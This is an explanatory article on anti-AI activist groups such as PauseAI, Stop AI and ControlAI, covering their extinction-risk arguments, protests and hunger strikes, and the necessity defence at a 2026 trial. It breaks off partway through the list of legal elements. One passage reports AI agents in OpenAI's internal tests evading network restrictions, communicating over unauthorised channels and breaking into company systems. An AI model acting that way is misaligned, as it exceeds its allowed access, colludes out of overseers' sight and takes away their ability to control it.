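# Activist campaigns against frontier AI labs and the use of legal process against their executives

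## The campaign groups and the claim that AI could cause human extinction

Since 2023 a handful of small organisations have campaigned to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. They target the frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. The groups believe that the AI these labs are trying to build could kill every human being. Many other people object to AI for different reasons, including its effect on jobs, copyright and the power that data centres use. Activists seeking a halt have marched, gone on hunger strike outside offices and chained doors shut, and some have ended up in court.

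Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all tasks. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, described it as systems that act on their own and can outcompete whole groups of people in business, science, engineering, military affairs and politics. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system roughly as capable as a person across most mental work, but usage varies. According to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which sounds close to superintelligence.

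Loose use of the term "superintelligence" becomes harmful when someone drafts a law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could make a fair case that some models already on sale meet the first half of that definition.

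### The extinction claim

Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, set out the argument at length in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They start from the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do, and argue that progress will not stop there. Their example is the game of Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest. Leahy argues that progress is likely to be fast, because once a system does AI engineering as well as a lab's best staff, the lab can run a million copies day and night to build its successor, which can then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

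The next part of the argument concerns control. Engineers train a modern AI model on a huge amount of data instead of writing it line by line, and the result is billions of numbers whose meaning nobody can directly read. Leahy, who rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 model in his college dorm room in 2019, told Democracy Now! that he could build it but could not understand it. He also cited an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside their systems. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, told KQED that there is "no way to prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever".

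The last step in the argument is that an uncontrolled system could be lethal. Bensinger and colleagues hold that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. It would not have to hate people to kill them. Morgan (2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration, in which a powerful system instructed only to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humans because they are in the way. Kirchner drew a comparison with the many less intelligent species that humans have wiped out.

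Some versions of this claim are much stronger than others. The institute's researchers expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Kirchner's version requires only that nobody can prove that extinction won't happen. His is easier to defend on the facts, but it is a weaker argument than he made it out to be, since nobody can prove that any powerful technology will stay safe forever. The conclusion "never build it" also requires the premise that the chance of disaster is large enough to outweigh the technology's possible benefits. Stop AI considered this objection in its founding proposal, using cures for cancer and a fix for climate change as examples of benefits, and replied that benefits cannot count until there is proof of permanent safety. That reply works if the chance of disaster is one in ten, but it does not obviously work if the chance is one in a billion.

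Much therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The figure campaigners quote most comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI. Bensinger and colleagues cite him as giving a 10% chance within 20 years, but also as saying in April 2024 that the risk is more than 50%. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams in November 2026, gives his estimate as 10–20%. Such a wide range from one expert suggests that the numbers are more judgement than calculation.

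Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that in July 2026, during internal tests at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions, communicated with one another over unauthorised channels and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another firm, Hugging Face. Accounts differ on how long this went unnoticed. Leahy spoke of months, while the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives nearly two weeks. Either way, the incident is good evidence that a leading lab can lose control of its own systems. It is weaker evidence that losing control could lead to extinction, since by Leahy's own account the damage was very small, and that claim still rests on argument.

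### Who holds the claim and who disputes it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for experts to sign, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most-cited AI researchers, among the signatories, along with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed.

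Campaigners treat the sentence as an admission. Activists against a bulldozer maker or a drug company have to prove the danger over the firm's denials, but the leaders of the AI firms had signed a statement of it themselves. In February 2025, Kirchner stood outside OpenAI's doors with a bullhorn and described the company as building something that "they admit could kill us all". That is nearly right, though the signatories gave no probability or date and did not promise to stop. Someone can sign in good faith and keep building AI, thinking that the risk is real and that a careful builder is better than a careless one. The sentence helps activists show that the danger is not a fantasy, but it gives much less support to their demand for a ban.

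A second statement, in October 2025, did make that demand. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for limits on AI since early 2023, gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Prince Harry and Hinton signed, as did the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By November 2026 Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, was publicly warning that people could lose control of self-improving systems, though he wanted the industry to change course and thought a good outcome possible.

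The psychologist Steven Pinker and the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx doubt the claim. Pinker objects that the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that extends upwards from animals through people to something all-knowing. He holds that any real intelligence is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The writer Scott Alexander quotes Pinker's objection in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and replies that later GPT models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones, that the trend will at some point carry them past humans, and that the worry doesn't depend on any subtler idea of intelligence.

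Alexander has the stronger argument about the trend. By his account, Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that the models would get much more intelligent, and they have kept improving. But Pinker's point about observation still applies to pace, because a system that has to run experiments or move things in the physical world may gain power more slowly than one that only has to think. They probably disagree mainly about whether it would gain power slowly enough for people to notice and intervene, and neither side has much evidence on that.

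### The four groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the protest groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The name comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI has been a registered Dutch charity since February 2024, with an unpaid board and funding from donations, grants and merchandise sales, according to its *Legal Information*. It lists chapters in a dozen countries, from Nigeria to Serbia, as well as a British branch. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on animal welfare. PauseAI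 UK warned supporters that funding from the international body would run out at the end of June 2026, but it still brought hundreds of people onto the streets of London that November.

PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty among all UN member states and an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, with the power to approve or refuse large training runs. Developers could not train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, until they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or if its expected capabilities exceeded GPT-4's. Narrow tools, such as software that spots cancers in scans, would stay legal. The labs passed GPT-4's level long ago, so the ban would now cover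 almost any new general model they trained. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case it wants the ban to be permanent.

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest pledges to stay nonviolent and obey all applicable laws, under the group's published code of conduct.

That rule led Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI and wanted to break the law openly and without violence, to start Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on smarter-than-human AI, and its members have blocked OpenAI's entrance to draw attention to that demand. The founders' proposal cites research finding that peaceful movements nearly always succeed if they draw in 3.5% of a population. The founders hoped that barricades and arrests would recruit that many people.

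Stop AI's founders demand much more than PauseAI, though both groups fear that AI could cause human extinction. Both use the figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. PauseAI would stop developers from training new models above it, while Stop AI's founders would have governments destroy the existing ones, break up the companies that specialise in them, and then lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup>. The lower limit looks like a mistake. The proposal compares it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, but a training limit applies to total operations, and an ordinary laptop performs 10<sup>12</sup> operations in about a second. Read literally, the limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, including spam filters. The founders expected disruption, and wrote that the collapse of infrastructure would be better than extinction.

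Both founders have left the group, Reichstadter in August 2025 and Kirchner in a violent break that November. Earlier that autumn the group had elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as its leader. He described its aim as a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). By April 2026 five people shared the leadership. The organisation has always been tiny. KQED described it as mostly a few people who had once lived in the same house in West Oakland, and a 2026 press conference at San Francisco's City Hall drew about 20 people, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

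ControlAI lobbies legislators and holds no demonstrations. It began in 2023 and grew out of Conjecture, Leahy's AI start-up, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. It is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Its staff of fewer than 15 meet legislators, tell them plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for their support. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, that more than 110 in the UK backed its campaign, and that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs do so. These figures are the group's own, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who don't, but the numbers are striking for such a small group.

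ControlAI wants a law that would make creating superintelligence a crime. Leahy compares creating it to building a nuclear bomb, which no government lets a private company attempt. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects the lab chiefs' idea of "pacing" development, arguing that a slower route to superintelligence ends in the same place. Other AI work could continue under the ban. ControlAI drafted a bill along these lines for Britain, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law. The Sanders and Casar bill, from the same week, goes further than ControlAI's approach because it would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules. Individuals who broke the ban could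 get up to 20 years in prison.

Evitable is the newest of the four. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who had helped set up the British government's AI safety institute, launched it in late 2025. In the post announcing it, *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argued that since nobody knows how fast AI will advance, nobody should risk everyone's life on the assumption that progress will stall. Krueger wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and has suggested that the surest way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. Evitable works through media appearances and public messaging. Around New Year 2026, its appeal on the funding site Manifund had raised $5,182 of its $1.5 million goal, according to Krueger's page there, *Evitable*. It may well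 have had other funding, since it was also advertising for staff.

### Other protests against AI

A lab could satisfy most protesters by paying authors for their work, dropping its military customers, building no data centres where the neighbours object and finding new jobs for the people its software replaces. PauseAI and Stop AI would still protest, because the lab would still be training more powerful systems.

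The London marches of late 2026 show the difference between the groups fairly well. At PauseAI UK's march in November, people told reporters that they feared human extinction and wanted AI training to stop. On 5 December, hundreds more marched to Downing Street with a different group, Pull the Plug, supported by Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK. *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (News, 2026) reported that opponents of local data centres were among them. The group's spokesperson asked for "people-led regulation", though one banner read "Stop AI before it stops us".

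The campaigns also overlap deliberately, because the extinction groups know that public anger about jobs and data centres is far more common than fear of superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, with signs that made sense mainly to insiders. For a national walkout on 20 October 2026, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed Evitable as a partner alongside National Nurses United, the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. Extinction groups have also adopted demands about copyright and work. PauseAI's proposal includes a ban on training with copyrighted material, partly to protect copyright and partly to slow AI development. Stop AI's founders wanted professions to be able to vote AI tools out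 of their work.

Wynd Kaufmyn is the clearest example of a person with both motives. A retired engineering teacher, she joined Stop AI after meeting its founders at a protest over Palestine, and in 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted her for her part in the February 2025 blockade. Before the trial she told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Speaking to Democracy Now! from jail, she began with systems that "may kill all of us" and went on to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, surveillance, fascism, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. She described her cause to Morgan as a fight against corporations that run the world. By then Stop AI had deliberately adopted this broader message, because Hall thought that people shut down when they get too frightened. The message appeals to a larger audience, but it makes the group's demand harder to state, since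 a permanent ban on superintelligence would not address most of the problems Kaufmyn listed.

### Legal terms

These campaigns have involved both criminal and civil cases. In a *criminal case*, the state prosecutes someone for an offence and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt; a conviction can mean jail. In a *civil case*, one party sues another, usually for money or a court order, and in most cases only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Kaufmyn and her co-defendants were charged with *misdemeanours*, lesser crimes that in California carry no more than a year in a county jail.

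A *subpoena* is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and ignoring one can be punished as contempt of court. Someone who thinks the order is improper can file a *motion to quash*, which asks a judge to cancel it. Altman's lawyers did this after Stop AI's defence team had him served with a subpoena on a theatre stage in November 2025. A *deposition* is sworn testimony given before trial and outside the courtroom, in which lawyers question the witness and a court reporter records the answers. Depositions are routine in civil cases but rare in criminal ones.

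An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anyone who sues to halt the development of superintelligence has to ask for one, because damages compensate people for harm that has already happened, and the harm the activists warn of is human extinction, which would leave no one to compensate.

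## Protest, civil disobedience and disruption at AI companies

PauseAI and Stop AI split over whether protesters should break the law. That debate is much older than AI, and philosophers' definitions of civil disobedience help classify what activists have done at the companies' offices since 2024.

### Disobedience, direct action and coercion

Civil disobedience is open, deliberate, non-violent law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. The usual starting point is the American philosopher John Rawls's definition, given in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, of a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law". Rawls saw it as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Protesters may break a law other than the one they oppose. Rosa Parks broke the bus segregation rule she opposed, whereas someone who sits down in OpenAI's doorway breaks a trespass law they probably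 don't object to. Opponents of superintelligence have to break unrelated laws because no law requires anyone to build it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* counts speeches, petitions, boycotts and authorised marches as legal protest. These can be as sincere and public as a sit-in, and the only necessary difference is that nobody breaks the law.

"Direct action" is a looser term that activists often use for any confrontational protest. Martin Luther King Jr. used it for campaigns that created a crisis to force a negotiation. In a narrower and more useful sense, it means conduct that tries to stop the objectionable work itself, without first persuading the government or the public. For example, people who drive spikes into trees to keep loggers from sawing them want to save the trees, whether or not anyone hears about it.

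Coercion means interfering with people's choices to make them do what they otherwise would not. A legal protest can be coercive, as when a boycott ruins a business, and an illegal sit-in in an empty lobby may put no pressure on anyone. Some theorists hold that people who engage in civil disobedience should only try to persuade. Martin Luther King Jr. disagreed, and after the Montgomery bus boycott he concluded that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them.

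Blocking an AI company's gate fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience imperfectly. He had governments in mind, and OpenAI is a private company, though Stop AI's final demand is a ban that only governments could impose. Theorists also expect civil disobedients to accept the legal consequences. Before her trial, Wynd Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026) that she was "willing to accept the consequences" and guessed that she might get 30 days. She still fought the charges. That seems consistent, because a defendant who explains herself to a jury communicates more than one who pleads guilty, and she still takes the punishment if she loses. Some theorists disagree.

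### Rallies and the statement against Anthropic

PauseAI's protests outside company offices have mostly been small, according to Transformer. Participants promise to obey the law, follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety, and report threatening behaviour. A company can fairly easily ignore legal protests outside its offices, and much of the group's effort is aimed at legislators instead. In October 2025 PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament about SB-1047, a proposed California AI law. That December it helped organise a parliamentary debate, sending every MP a memo and drafting some of the speeches. Supporters have not been sure that marching achieves much. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a forum post about one round of rallies, described their effect as uncertain but expressed hope that they would widen the range of policies politicians feel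 able to discuss.

The best-known participants joined through a petition. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of researchers, academics and executives published the MisAnthropic Statement. It accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", of undercutting its own safety pledges and of lobbying for rules that suit it, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signers on the first day, and within about a week there were more than 1,000. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the nonprofit as joining a coalition, but its later newsletter, *AISN #86*, described it as leading the effort.

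Anthropic had supplied some of the evidence. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. In its filing for the share sale, it told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next.

The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, along with the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf of the AI firm Hugging Face and "Beff Jezos", the online persona behind e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Such a broad list is good publicity, but it makes the signers' motives hard to infer. Someone who wants faster progress could sign because Anthropic's lobbying annoys them, without believing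 that AI might kill everyone. The list shows that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of how many want it to stop.

The Center said it singled out Anthropic because the company has cultivated a responsible image more carefully than its rivals, and because AI safety groups depend on its money and so rarely criticise it. The Center also called Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the field, which looks exaggerated, since a year earlier Transformer had named a separate foundation, Coefficient Giving, as the main funder. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. The Center's statement probably came too late to affect what the first investors paid, because news reports had already put the price at $83 a share on the day it appeared.

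### The 2025 hunger strikes

Guido Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025, with a folding chair and a chalkboard. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no food. On the first day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives and use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. By the ninth day he was willing to accept less, and told Futurism's reporter for *Defiance AI-o*, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation."

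A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. In his announcement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's staff to do everything they could to stop the race to more powerful general AI. He asked DeepMind to halt if its competitors did the same. Trazzi fainted, and ended his fast on 11 September on the advice of two doctors, while Denys Sheremet, who had begun with him, carried on. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei never replied to him, and Morgan reports that neither company responded to the protest.

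These protests were extreme but lawful, since fasting on a pavement is not a crime. It is harder to decide whether they were coercive. Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive and violent, but thought fasts of moral pressure were persuasive. Reichstadter's promise to fast until Amodei met him was somewhat coercive, because many people would have held the company responsible if he had died. But he demanded only a meeting, and he stopped before the threat became serious. His fast was mostly an appeal to conscience. He told Sheremet the Bible story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

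The simplest explanation for the silence is prudence, since meeting one hunger striker encourages others to fast. But Trazzi's condition would have required little of DeepMind immediately, because the company would have had to stop only if its rivals did.

### The 2024 blockades of OpenAI

According to Stop AI's notice for the planned trial of Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, the two men blocked the road outside an OpenAI office at 1515 3rd Street, San Francisco, on Thursday 12 September 2024. They blocked the entrance to another, at 575 Florida Street, on Tuesday 24 September and Monday 21 October.

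Stop AI published the date, time and address of its October action in advance. An organiser explained the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Protesters would sit down at the gate, accept arrest, and return to block it again after each release, until a court held them in custody. At trial they would raise the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organiser hoped that if they won, they might be free to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content".

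Stop AI claimed in its announcement that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, which is direct action in the narrow sense. The organiser, however, thought a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together to restrict its data, uses and hardware. The second view is much more plausible, and it is a theory of protest, in which blocking the gate matters mainly because people will hear about it.

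The response from police and the courts was more visible than the company's. Police arrested several members over the following months, and the notice gave 6 January 2025 as the trial date but predicted a delay. No Stop AI member stood trial in San Francisco until 2026, when Kaufmyn was tried over the blockade of 22 February 2025.

### The occupation in Washington

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 students walked into the Gallup Building in Washington, which houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They held up a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours, police entered the lobby and arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

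The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the occupation with QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, as part of a month of actions in over 20 states urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of the student organisers, attributed it to a fear that her generation would have no jobs, no clean drinking water and no say in elections that technology companies buy. She did not mention extinction, so campaigners who fear superintelligence can count the occupation as pressure on a frontier lab, but not as support for the claim that AI threatens human extinction.

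It is still the clearest case of civil disobedience in this group of protests. The students acted openly and without violence, broke a trespass law they did not object to, and aimed their message at elected politicians. AI companies don't train models in lobbying offices, so the students can hardly have meant to stop that work by being there.

Extinction Rebellion, the climate group whose members now mentor Stop AI, had similarly mixed its causes a year earlier. Two of its activists sprayed chalk on Meta's New York windows to protest against the company's AI expansion, and one of their messages was "Zuck Loves Trump".

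### The moral argument for breaking the law

Activists who block doors argue that the danger from superintelligence is grave and near, that the companies admit it, that lawful means work too slowly to prevent it, and that blocking doors helps. If all of that is true, a trespass conviction is minor by comparison. At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, made the case in terms of self-defence. He said the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take non-violent direct action at once.

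In 2024 Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction at more than 99%. Its organiser defended the number by arguing that complex systems eventually fail, so even a small chance of lethal failure builds up to near certainty over a long enough time. The arithmetic is sound if the chance stays constant. For example, a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up to more than 99% after about 4,600 years. But a risk spread over thousands of years is not an emergency, and if the yearly chance shrinks as engineers learn, the total may never come close to 99%. The organiser also thought that AGI within a year "makes no sense".

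Sympathisers objected quickly. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, warned that the figure would force even natural supporters in PauseAI to distance themselves. The organiser's post had already called experts' guesses about extinction a poor guide and preferred to work through people's reasoning. It based the necessity defence on harms that OpenAI was already doing, such as disinformation, deepfakes and heavy energy use. This doesn't quite justify the blockade, because few people think those harms are bad enough to warrant blocking a company's gate indefinitely. Extinction would be bad enough, but in 2024 Stop AI had not shown that it was near.

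By September 2026 the activists had better evidence from inside a lab. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought the two firms cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make an AI's goals match people's), publicly agreed with him. Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, though he thought the threat from current models was low. The 10% figure is one man's estimate, but he is well placed to make it and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

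The claim that the companies admit the danger is the best supported of the four, though the admissions cover different dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that four of Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It also lists Amodei's warning to Congress that AI could enable bioweapons within two or three years and his remark about threats to "the lives of millions of people". Terrorist misuse and uncontrollable superintelligence are different problems, and a blockade meant to prevent one may do nothing about the other.

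Coxon, though he was resigning in protest, fairly described the executives' answer to the charge, which is that Anthropic races because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. The activists reply that a danger does not become acceptable because a rival would otherwise create it. They can add that every company in the race can give the same excuse. Trazzi's demand addressed the executives' argument well, because it required DeepMind to stop only if the others did too.

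**Lawful means are too slow.** The companies' retreat from their own promises supports this argument. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that firms which once broadly prohibited military work now take it. An earlier forum post, *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, concluded that goodwill towards OpenAI had failed and that outsiders should put more pressure on it. Stop AI also cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence, though the organiser doubted that most of them felt strongly about an answer that took one click.

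Broken company promises, however, show only that voluntary restraint fails. Legislation is another lawful means, and Stop AI could not have known that ordinary politics would fail when it started its blockades in the year of its founding, barely 16 months after PauseAI's first rally. The activists answer that time is short. "We are in an emergency," Reichstadter wrote at the start of his fast. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." The bills that legislators introduced in Britain and the United States in September 2026 count somewhat against him, because they show that lawful lobbying can put a ban before a legislature, though they have not shown that it can get one passed.

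PauseAI favours dialogue over disruption. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which it published after the attacks on Sam Altman's home, argues that a pause is "entirely achievable" by democratic means and that decision makers are already coming round after hearing from constituents and attending events. PauseAI wants to bring citizens, politicians and the industry into one discussion, which is difficult if activists have just blocked a company's doors.

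The blockades probably had almost no physical effect, because programmers can work from home and companies train their models in data centres. Stop AI's plan was also limited because protesters in custody can't block anything. A larger movement could do more, but Stop AI has not attracted one. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, although the case was the group's best chance of publicity. The earlier hope that outside pressure would shrink the labs financially has also fared badly. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions* described OpenAI as always close to financial collapse and dependent on investors for cash. Since then, investors have put more than $81 billion into its closest rival in a single share sale.

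The dispute over publicity is about whether breaking the law attracts people or repels them. PauseAI wants its members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy. A critic of the October 2024 announcement similarly said that its capital letters and exclamation marks could make the activists look crazy, and thought that climate protesters could get away with more because a large body of scientific work supports them. Another commenter replied that climate activists also make claims that go beyond the science, and this hasn't stopped them. Stop AI's founders expected arrests to draw people in, but so far few have come.

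PauseAI's published reasons are stronger against violence than against a peaceful sit-in. It calls violence morally wrong, and its code forbids verbal aggression. That would rule out what a Stop AI protester did at a conference in February 2025, jumping on stage and shouting abuse at Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs a trust that oversees Anthropic. Neither reason applies to sitting silently in a doorway, but PauseAI's concern for trust does. It thinks politicians will listen to a group that obeys the law, a tactical judgement on which decent people could disagree. PauseAI has consistently kept to its rule against breaking the law. So has PauseAI US, which has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI began, though PauseAI has since officially withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US.

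A more general difficulty is that anyone who sincerely believes a grave wrong is happening inside a building can use the same argument. People who blockade abortion clinics reason in much the same way. Reichstadter, who in June 2022 spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, would presumably not accept the argument from them. Sincerity is enough to make an act civil disobedience, since Rawls's definition does not require the protester to be right. Justifying the act takes more, and for AI it also depends on the claim that the danger is near.

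### A door chained while the office is closed

Members of Stop AI have also chained doors shut. The blockade of 22 February 2025 fell on a Saturday, when most offices are closed, so it is not obvious whether the protesters were trying to stop work or attract attention.

One way to decide whether the protesters want to stop the work or to be seen is to ask what they would count as success. If the chain held all weekend but no journalist or passer-by noticed it, protesters who wanted to stop the work should be pleased, and those who wanted to be seen should be disappointed. If the police cut it in ten minutes in front of television cameras, the reactions should be reversed.

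By this test, a weekend chain mostly serves to attract attention. Stop AI looked forward to its trial as the first time that "a jury of normal people" would hear about the extinction threat. Even the weekday blockades seem aimed at publicity. Announcing when and where a sit-in will happen gives a company time to tell its staff to stay home, so it works better for attracting reporters than for stopping work.

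The activists could reply that some engineers at AI companies work on Saturdays and that any delay counts when the stakes are this high. This argument has some force if people were trying to get in, but it would be more convincing if the protesters had chosen the door of a data centre, where the computers run all week.

Whether a protest is classed as communication or as an attempt to prevent harm matters legally as well as philosophically. Chaining a door on a Saturday is easier to defend morally as communication, because it interferes with fewer people. But a protester who pleads necessity has to argue that the act was meant to prevent harm, which is harder to believe when fewer people are in the building.

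## The necessity defence and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI had wanted to plead necessity since its first blockades, and Wynd Kaufmyn's trial in 2026 was its first chance in San Francisco. Someone who pleads necessity admits the act and asks the jury to excuse it because it prevented a greater harm. Judges usually give the examples of prisoners who escape from a burning jail and a lost hiker who takes food from a cabin to survive.

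### The blockade of 22 February 2025

OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street was closed on the Saturday of the blockade. Guido Reichstadter told the people gathered there that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, KQED reported. He then locked the front doors with a steel chain and sat down in front of them with Kaufmyn and several others.

OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). The protesters refused to move, so police cited them and cut the chain. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and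 refusing to disperse at a riot. Although the last charge refers to a riot, the prosecutors' own account describes people sitting in front of a door.

Prosecutors meant to try Kaufmyn together with Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner. All three admitted blocking OpenAI's business and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. The necessity defence suited them because it doesn't require defendants to deny what they did.

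### What a defendant has to prove

California's legislature never wrote a general necessity defence into law. The state's appeal courts built it up case by case, and judges explain it to juries using a model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant must prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or another person;
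2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her act did not create a danger greater than the one it averted;
4. she really believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too;
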